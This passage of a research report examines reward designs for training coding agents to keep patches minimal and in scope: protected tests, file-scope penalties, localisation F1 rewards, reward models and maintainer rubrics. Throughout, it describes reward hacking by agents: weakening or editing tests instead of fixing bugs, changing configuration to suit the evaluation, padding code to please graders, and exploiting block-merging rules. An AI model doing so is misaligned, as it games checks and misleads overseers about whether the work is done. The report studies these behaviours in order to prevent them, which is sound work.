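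The baseline is simpler for code in one respect, because a copy of a repository does not change while the agent does nothing, but it is just as hard to choose how to measure change. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalises changes in what an agent can achieve, instead of counting differences in the environment. A line count has the weakness this approach tries to avoid, since renaming a variable can change a hundred lines without affecting what the program does. Changing `+=` to `-=` in the basket function alters only one character but makes every total wrong.

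## Do limits on which files may change work better?

A file-scope limit makes the reward depend on which files or functions a patch touches, rather than on how much it changes. It can protect particular files, such as tests, more directly than a diff-size penalty can. Nobody appears to have trained the same repository agent with and without such a limit, so it is unknown whether one would also reduce unnecessary code.

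A reward can take account of location in three ways:

- A hard rule withholds the reward from any patch that changes a protected file, even if the patch passes the tests.
- A graded penalty subtracts a little for each file or function outside an expected set.
- A localisation reward scores how well the agent identifies the places that need to change.

### Protecting tests with a hard rule

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, use a hard rule to protect tests. In their system, one agent writes a test for the issue. A second agent repairs the code, sees the test's output and revises its patch. The repair agent may not change tests, since it could otherwise weaken the check instead of fixing the bug. While training the repair agent, the researchers replace the written test with one of the task's own fail-to-pass tests, and the reward has five levels:

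| Result of the final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid, or makes a forbidden change to tests | 0 |
| Fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test but fails the full test suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both after at least one revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

The four attempts at the basket bug from the discussion of test edits show the effect. Suppose that each attempt is a first patch and that the rule also forbids new tests, as the agent's instructions suggest. The mean reward is 0.4. Tao and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are:

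| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: fix only | 1.5 | +1.1 |
| B: fix and a new test | 0 | −0.4 |
| C: weakened test, no fix | 0 | −0.4 |
| D: failed fix | 0.1 | −0.3 |

A working fix submitted with a new test scores lower than a failed fix. The agent's instructions tell it to submit only changes to non-test files, so it can avoid the lower score by writing a test, running it and leaving it out of the patch. But then a reviewer never sees the test.

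The repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without test feedback before training and 68.3% after, so an agent can improve under such a rule. Tao and colleagues do not report how often agents broke the rule, and none of their ablations removes it. The harness also provides another safeguard, because it applies each patch to a clean copy of the repository and adds the test itself.

Breaking the rule lowers the reward by 1.5 if the patch would otherwise have passed at the first attempt, but by only 0.1 if it would have failed. The penalty is therefore smallest on tasks the agent can't solve, where the agent may have the most to gain from changing a test. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes a harsher scale for a model that writes whole files, in which a prohibited edit scores much lower than a failed attempt without one. A prohibited edit scores −1, code that does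 not compile scores −0.5, and code that compiles but fails some tests normally scores between 0 and 0.6.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) takes the gentler approach of reverting edits to test files, which occurred at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before its defences were in place. Attempt B then keeps its full reward. Reverting edits seems preferable when the only concern is an accurate score. A hard rule may still be useful if the agent will later work where nothing restores the tests, because the rule trains the agent to leave them alone.

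A hard rule could protect a dependency manifest, the file that lists the packages a project needs, in the same way. An agent that added a package to the list would lose its reward, but it could still import an unlisted package that the task image contains without losing the reward. The rule would also need exceptions for issues whose proper fix is to update a package.

Protecting these files does not prevent unnecessary changes to ordinary code. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to correct how the documentation tool Sphinx separates a parameter's name from its type. Its first patch changed an unrelated parser. It then used the test output to find the right file, but it left the first change in place. The final patch still passed the official tests, which would have earned a reward of 1.0 during training.

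### Rewarding the agent for naming the right places

Researchers have tested localisation rewards much more thoroughly, though on agents that only search. In *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads an issue, explores the repository through a terminal and submits a list of files, modules and functions to change. The researchers compare this list with the places that the developer patch modified. The reward is the sum of three F1 scores, one each for files, modules and functions.

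F1 combines precision, the share of named places that are correct, with recall, the share of correct places that the agent named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the web shop's developers fixed an issue by changing `basket.py` and `checkout.py`. The table also shows F2, which gives more weight to recall, and F0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

| Files the agent names | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F0.5 |
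|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, plus two others | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Only `basket.py` | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Naming extra files lowers the reward because F1 includes precision. If two files are correct, an agent that names both along with two unnecessary files loses a third of the reward, the same as an agent that names only one of the correct files. A reward based on recall alone would give the maximum score to an agent that named every file in the repository.

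Models trained with this reward do name fewer wrong files. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A^2Agent*, compare localisation agents on SWE-bench Verified, including the CodeScout models and the Qwen3 models they started from:

| Model | File precision, before → after | File recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 49.7% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 67.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 36.5% → 71.0% | 71.2% → 68.7% |

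The larger model's precision almost doubled, while its recall fell by only 2.5 points.

A comparison before and after training does not show which part of the reward was responsible. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, come closer to isolating it. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then continued with reinforcement learning under different rewards. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python issues, the results were:

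| Training | File precision | File recall | File F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 48.5% | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| Followed by F1 reward | 64.8% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Followed by F2 reward | 47.0% | 75.8% | 55.5% |

With less weight on precision, the model found slightly more of the correct files but listed many more wrong ones. The same was true for issues in seven other programming languages. This is good evidence that penalizing extra files changes which files a model lists.

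The best weighting of precision and recall depends on what the list of files is for. *CodeGrep* (2026) favours precision because wrong files clutter the context of the coding agent that receives the list, while the agent can usually recover from a missing file. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses F2, which favours recall, to give a coding agent some credit for finding relevant files in failed attempts.

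These rewards score the agent's list of files or its search, not its patch. An agent could name the right two files and then edit ten others without losing any localisation reward. To limit editing, the reward would have to measure precision over the files that the patch changes.

### Charging for each file outside an expected set

A graded penalty would act on the patch directly, but there is very little evidence about it. The survey by Masud and colleagues sorts rewards into five types, based on execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval, test coverage and learned preferences. None of these is a penalty for changing the wrong files. The survey covers papers up to December 2025, so it would not include newer attempts.

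The nearest example is *AiXapply* (2026), which trains a small model to merge an edit into a complete file. When the merged file is not equivalent to the correct one, the reward weights wrong lines inside the intended region at 0.25 and unintended changes outside it at 0.35. The developers consider changes outside the region more harmful than imperfect edits inside it. But the model is given the intended edit, while an agent resolving an issue has to work out where to make the change.

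Suppose the shop's prices sometimes arrive as text, and the developers fixed this by converting them in `basket.py`. The table below compares the three designs on patches that all pass the hidden tests. The hard rule protects only test files, and the graded penalty is 0.2 for each changed file that is not in the developers' patch. The last column gives the F1 score, computed from the files each patch changes.

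| Patch | Hard rule | Graded penalty | File F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix in `basket.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete rewrite of `basket.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix in `basket.py`, plus changes to two other source files | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fix in `basket.py`, plus a new test file | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Valid fix in `loader.py`, where the prices are read | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

All three designs miss the rewrite because it stays within an allowed file. The last row shows the opposite mistake. Converting the prices as they are read may be as good as the developers' fix, or better, but an F1 score counts it as completely wrong.

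GRPO can magnify the graded penalty, making it less lenient than it looks. If seven of eight attempts fix `basket.py` and one fixes `loader.py`, the mean reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The fix in `loader.py` then has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a failed attempt would get among seven successes. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Tao and colleagues do, would make the advantage −0.175.

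The expected set of files is also hard to obtain. For past issues, the developer patch can supply it, but Lasbordes and colleagues point out that this patch is only one possible solution. A limit based on the patch would also penalise a sensible new module whose name differed from the developer's. Sutawika and colleagues discard issues whose fixes create or delete files, partly because an agent cannot predict what a new file will be called.

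For tasks without a developer patch, another model would have to predict the expected set of files. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the agent with the highest file F1, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a recall of 82.9%, so a limit based on its predictions would leave out, on average, about 17% of the files that the developers changed.

An agent cannot get around a file-scope limit by squeezing code onto fewer lines, as it can with a diff-size penalty. It could still put new code in an allowed file where it does not belong. In the web shop, it might add currency conversion to `basket.py` instead of the module that handles currencies. The patch would touch fewer files but make the project harder to maintain.

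### How much unneeded code would a limit catch?

Goel and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate for whole repositories. The removal test found 3,753 unneeded blocks of code, and 43% of them were outside every function the developers had touched. Combined with the earlier count of 2,607 outside blocks among 14,591, this implies approximately the following split:

| Location of the block | Unneeded to pass the tests | Needed | Total |
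|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the developers' functions | 1,615 | 990 | 2,607 |
| Inside the developers' functions | 2,140 | 9,845 | 11,984 |

About 62% of the blocks outside the developers' functions were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 18% of those inside, so location helps predict whether a block is needed. But a limit based on those functions would miss 57% of the unneeded blocks. About 38% of the blocks it penalised would be needed, perhaps because the agent had fixed the bug in a different function or moved part of the fix into a helper.

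A limit based on files would catch no more than this, and probably less, because many blocks outside the developers' functions may still be in files the developers changed. Goel and colleagues do not report how many are. Both kinds of limit would also miss more than the table shows. The removal test cannot detect unnecessary code within a single-block rewrite, so the 2,140 do not include such rewriting inside an allowed function.

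The estimate describes patches by agents that were already trained, and training with a limit could change where agents put their code. An agent might learn to leave out an unnecessary fallback in another function, or it might move the fallback into a function where it isn't penalized.

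## Can a grader tell needed changes from unneeded ones?

A grader that examines what a patch does can recognise some unneeded code that a line count or a list of allowed files would miss. Xiaomi reports that training with such a grader led to smaller patches that stayed within the task. But many graders are trained on test results and miss the same problems the tests miss, and researchers have rarely checked whether a grader agrees with human reviewers about which changes are needed.

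### Similarity to the developer patch

The simplest way to grade content is to compare the agent's patch with the developers'. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, made this comparison the entire reward, because running tests for real projects is expensive and many projects have no working test environment. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Any other answer scores its similarity to the developer patch, which a standard Python function computes as

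similarity = 2 × M / T

where M is the number of characters that match in the same order and T is the total number of characters in both patches. Extra edits increase T but not M, so they lower the score without anyone running a test.

The table applies the formula to the basket bug, using only the changed lines. A real patch also contains file names and surrounding code, which would change the exact figures.

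| Patch | Passes the tests | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' fix | Yes | 1.00 |
| The same fix plus a check for a missing basket | Yes | 0.65 |
| The loop replaced with `return sum(prices)` | Yes | 0.48 |
| `total -= p` becomes `total = p` | No | 0.99 |

The score discourages the unrequested check. But it also gives less than half the full reward to a valid and arguably neater solution, and nearly the full reward to an incorrect fix that is missing just one character.

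The reward can still teach a model to repair code. Wei and colleagues used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose among them. This result does not show whether training made the model's patches smaller.

In one of their early experiments, the prompt contained only the files that the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. The researchers reduced this problem by adding relevant files that needed no change. The choice of training examples can therefore encourage broad edits, whatever the reward.

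Later systems, including Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, have mostly used test results instead. Zhong and colleagues still compared each patch with the developer's, but only by size, and multiplied the result by a test score. A working fix that differs from the developer's but is similar in size therefore loses little reward, while a wrong fix loses more.

### Reward models that learn from tests

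A reward model is a language model trained to score answers. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained one to read an agent's whole attempt and predict whether it solved the issue. The reward is the predicted probability of success, so two attempts that pass the tests can receive different scores. Adding this reward model to reinforcement learning raised the share of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by 3 percentage points compared with using tests alone.

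*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R4P, a model that compares four patches for the same issue and picks out the correct ones. Once trained, it needs neither tests nor a developer patch. Its verdicts matched the test results for 72.2% of 1,340 patches, compared with 76.2% for GPT-5. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with R4P as its only reward reached a Pass@1 of 26.2%, about 10 points higher than before training.

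Neither project trained its reward model to recognise unneeded changes. The labels came from tests, so a patch with fifty unneeded lines was labelled good if it passed. Shum and colleagues mention only fail-to-pass tests when describing their labelling, so a patch that broke existing behaviour may have been labelled good too. R4P also does not distinguish between patches it classifies as correct. Xu, Tan and colleagues point out that it is hard to rank two correct patches, but a reward for staying in scope requires such a ranking.

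Like the patch-scoring model in *BoostAPR*, these models may still learn to give long patches lower scores. But the lower scores would reflect a prediction about correctness, and they would also penalize large changes that the task requires.

Both accuracy figures measure agreement with tests, not with people. Shum and colleagues also show that a grader can be good at choosing among attempts but fail as a training reward. Two of their early reward models were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, improving the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But one scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one 76.4% of the time, and the other only 66.9%. Performance improved steadily in training with the first model but collapsed with the second. A grader that can pick the tidiest of several patches may still be a poor training reward.

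### Ranking the patches that pass

Few laboratories appear to describe rewarding agents for keeping code changes in scope during training, but Xiaomi does so in detail for its MiMo-V2.6 models. Both of its two methods keep the test result and add a judgement of quality.

For some tasks with high pass rates, an agent studies earlier attempts and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that task. Another agent then scores each new attempt against it:

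reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The solution score covers qualities such as edge-case handling and consistency with the surrounding code, and the behaviour score covers how the agent gathered evidence and checked its work. A failed patch still gets 0, but passing patches can now get different scores, so the model can learn even from a group in which every attempt passes.

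For the other coding tasks, a grader looks at all the attempts in a group together and ranks the passing patches. It considers whether

- the approach suits the problem,
- the code carries it out without omissions or unnecessary fallbacks,
- the patch is minimal relative to the necessary changes,
- it avoids unintended effects outside the task, and
- it follows the project's conventions.

Each passing patch gets a quality factor *f* between 0 and 1. Its advantage A, which Xiaomi does not divide by the standard deviation, then becomes

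new advantage = λ × *f* × A

where λ is chosen so that the total positive advantage stays the same. Take the four attempts at the basket bug, of which the first two pass. Their advantages are +0.5 each, and those of the failures are −0.5 each. Suppose the grader gives the minimal fix a factor of 1 and the fix with the extra check a factor of 0.5. Then λ is 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33, and the new advantages are +0.67 and +0.33. Training still reinforces the patch with the check, but half as strongly. (In practice, Xiaomi also caps λ and recentres the advantages.)

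A grader that only redistributes the positive advantage must penalise rewrites more than one that changes the reward directly, because failures keep their full negative advantages and rewrites still benefit from failing less often. In the earlier group of 20 attempts, a passing rewrite had to lose about 29% of its reward before training favoured local fixes. With redistribution, the factor for rewrites has to be below about 0.43, a cut of 57%.

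Xiaomi compared runs of its smaller, 310-billion-parameter model with and without the ranking. Without it, attempts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate was hard to keep raising. Separate audits of the patches from a maintainer's point of view found that models trained without the ranking increasingly added speculative compatibility code, suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed configuration to suit the evaluation. Models trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches that stayed within the request.

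This is the closest evidence we have to a controlled comparison on whole repositories, and it suggests that training on tests alone broadens patches there. It is weaker than the single-function experiments because Xiaomi doesn't report patch sizes or how often each behaviour occurred. The grader also judged several qualities at once and cancelled the reward for confirmed cheating, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the scope criteria.

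Grading accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost of the larger model's reinforcement learning, or roughly $330,000 of $2.6 million.

A grader can also reward the unneeded code it is supposed to discourage. According to *The Verification Horizon*, when graders judge web pages from their source code alone, models can write longer code to get a higher score. The Qwen Team instead used a grader that operates the finished page in a browser. The team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. Xiaomi's designs limit the problem because a patch that fails the tests earns nothing, whatever the grader's assessment. Among passing patches, though, a model could still learn to raise its score without improving the patch, and Xiaomi does not report how often the grader's rankings match those of human reviewers.

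### Standards written by maintainers

Another approach is to have a project's maintainers write down what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the company Cognition that does this. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores 0 if it violates any "blocker", a criterion whose violation would stop a merge. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

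Scope is one of the criteria, and a maintainer can make it a blocker. The automatic check can limit which files change, how many lines or files change, and how much the code grows. It can also use a language model to check that a change stays within, say, one function. Because the limits are set for each task, they can be loose for a project-wide rename and strict for a one-line bug, which is not possible with a general diff-size penalty.

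Other criteria cover differences that neither tests nor line counts reveal. One task is to create a helper for warning messages and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is correct, but the maintainers treat this as a blocker because the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the helper sends its messages.

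Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps most of the method and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent has to fix both. A change can therefore be necessary even if the user never mentioned it, and a grader that only penalised extra edits would grade such a task incorrectly.

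The new version has 43% more blockers per task than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at release, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks changed in several ways, so these drops do not show how often models fail by doing too little.

In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews uncovered edge cases that the original developers had missed. This is another reason not to treat the merged change as the ideal answer.

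FrontierCode is an evaluation, and its method would be hard to use for training. One of Xiaomi's training steps uses 1,568 tasks, and writing standards for that many at 40 hours each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. A language model could write the standards instead, but it would have to work out what each task requires. In the Qwen Team's experiments, an agent did part of this job by judging whether a task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Compared with human labels, its F1 score was about 0.91 for clarity but only 0.81 for the match, even with the reference patch to help.

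Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts fewer wrong solutions than SWE-bench Pro, with an 81% lower false positive rate. This comparison does not measure whether a second maintainer would set the same scope limits. Maintainers in METR's study disagreed about patches that their own projects had already merged, so no grader could match every reviewer.

### Removing unneeded code afterwards

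An alternative to grading a patch is to remove the changes it does not need. Goel and colleagues tested two ways to do this without the grading tests, which a user would not have. In a self-audit, the model must justify every block of its patch and drop any it cannot. In test-based pruning, a program undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass.

The researchers judged the results by their stricter check, which also compares behaviour with the developers' version.

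| Method | Share of unneeded blocks removed (recall) | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and the project's regression tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds almost twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of the code it removes was needed. Most of these mistakes involve behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests exercise. Pruning also breaks about one working fix in nine. The methods were not compared on the same patches, because pruning was possible for only 2,495 of them. The others had no separate test command or failed an initial check.

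The self-audit is safer, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the unneeded code in place. When asked, models apparently identify some of their unneeded code but give reasons for keeping most of it.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, called a refiner, to shorten patches. Its training data paired long and short patches that fix the same issue. They made most of the pairs by having GPT-5.2 inflate concise developer patches, for instance by adding needless helper functions, rewriting whole functions, or catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its cause. The refiner, based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to recover the original patch. Some examples were already concise and had to be left unchanged, so that the refiner would not learn to shorten every patch. A second stage of training taught it to prefer the developer patch to its own longer attempts.

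After refinement, the average patch across the four repair systems had 4.24% more changed lines than the developers' patches, down from 242.14% more. The number of solved issues stayed the same or rose in almost every setting. It can rise because the refiner also receives the issue and the relevant code, and sometimes corrects a patch that did not work.

The largest gains, of 23 to 42 issues, come from a mode that runs tests and keeps the original patch if the refined one fails. If those tests also determine whether an issue counts as solved, this mode cannot lose a solved issue. It also gives the system two chances at each issue. Patches in this mode were 18.55% larger than the developers' patches. SWE-agent still gained 24 issues when the refined patch always replaced the original, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the tests.

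Refinement may sometimes remove too much. The refined patches' net growth (lines added minus lines deleted) was 39.75% lower than that of the developers' patches. They may be neater, or they may leave out behaviour that the tests do not check.

### Using these tools in training

These tools could be used to clean the examples a model is trained on. Goel and colleagues recommend removing code that the tests do not need from successful attempts before supervised fine-tuning, though they have not tried it. Agents write most of the unneeded code while writing the fix, so cleaning an attempt would require rewriting those editing steps as well as deleting stray debugging steps. Breakage from pruning would matter less in training than in everyday use, because the grading tests are available to filter out any cleaned patch that no longer works.

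A refiner could supply cleaned examples too. A diff-size penalty has no baseline on real issues, but it could compare each patch with the refiner's version of that patch. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

A more direct option is to set the reward to the test result multiplied by necessity precision, the share of a patch's blocks needed to pass the tests. For the basket bug, the minimal fix would score 1, the fix with the extra check 0.5, and the two failures 0. The GRPO advantages would be +1.51 for the minimal fix, +0.30 for the fix with the extra check, and −0.90 for each failure. Unlike a line count, this reward would not penalise a large change if every block in it were needed.

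Checking each block would take a lot of compute, because each one requires another test run. The patches in Goel and colleagues' data average 4.5 blocks on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE. Leaving out changes to tests and documentation would reduce the number of runs.

The more serious problem is that code may be wanted even if every test passes without it. The grading tests alone classify a third of the developers' own code blocks as unneeded, while the stricter check classifies only 3% that way. A model rewarded for writing only necessary code, or trained on examples cleaned with the same tests, would learn to leave out such code. For instance, it might handle a missing price only in the one place that the tests check.

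An agent could also raise its score by making more unneeded edits. In the fix with the extra check, two unchanged lines separate the check from the correction, so the two edits count as separate blocks. Suppose the agent also needlessly changes `total = 0` to `total = 0.0`. Only one unchanged line now separates the edits, so Goel and colleagues' rules merge them into a single block. Undoing that block brings back the bug, so the whole patch counts as needed and its score rises from 0.5 to 1. The merging rule is harmless when researchers measure finished patches, but a model in training could learn to exploit it.

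Counting the agent's own tests would protect some useful code that the official tests miss, but it would also let the agent justify any code by writing a test for it. If the agent adds a test that a missing basket totals 0, the check for a missing basket becomes necessary. FrontierCode requires an agent's tests to fail on the original code, but this test would meet that requirement because the original function raises an error for a missing basket. The failure shows that the test detects the change, but a grader would still have to decide from the issue and the rest of the project whether a missing basket should total 0.
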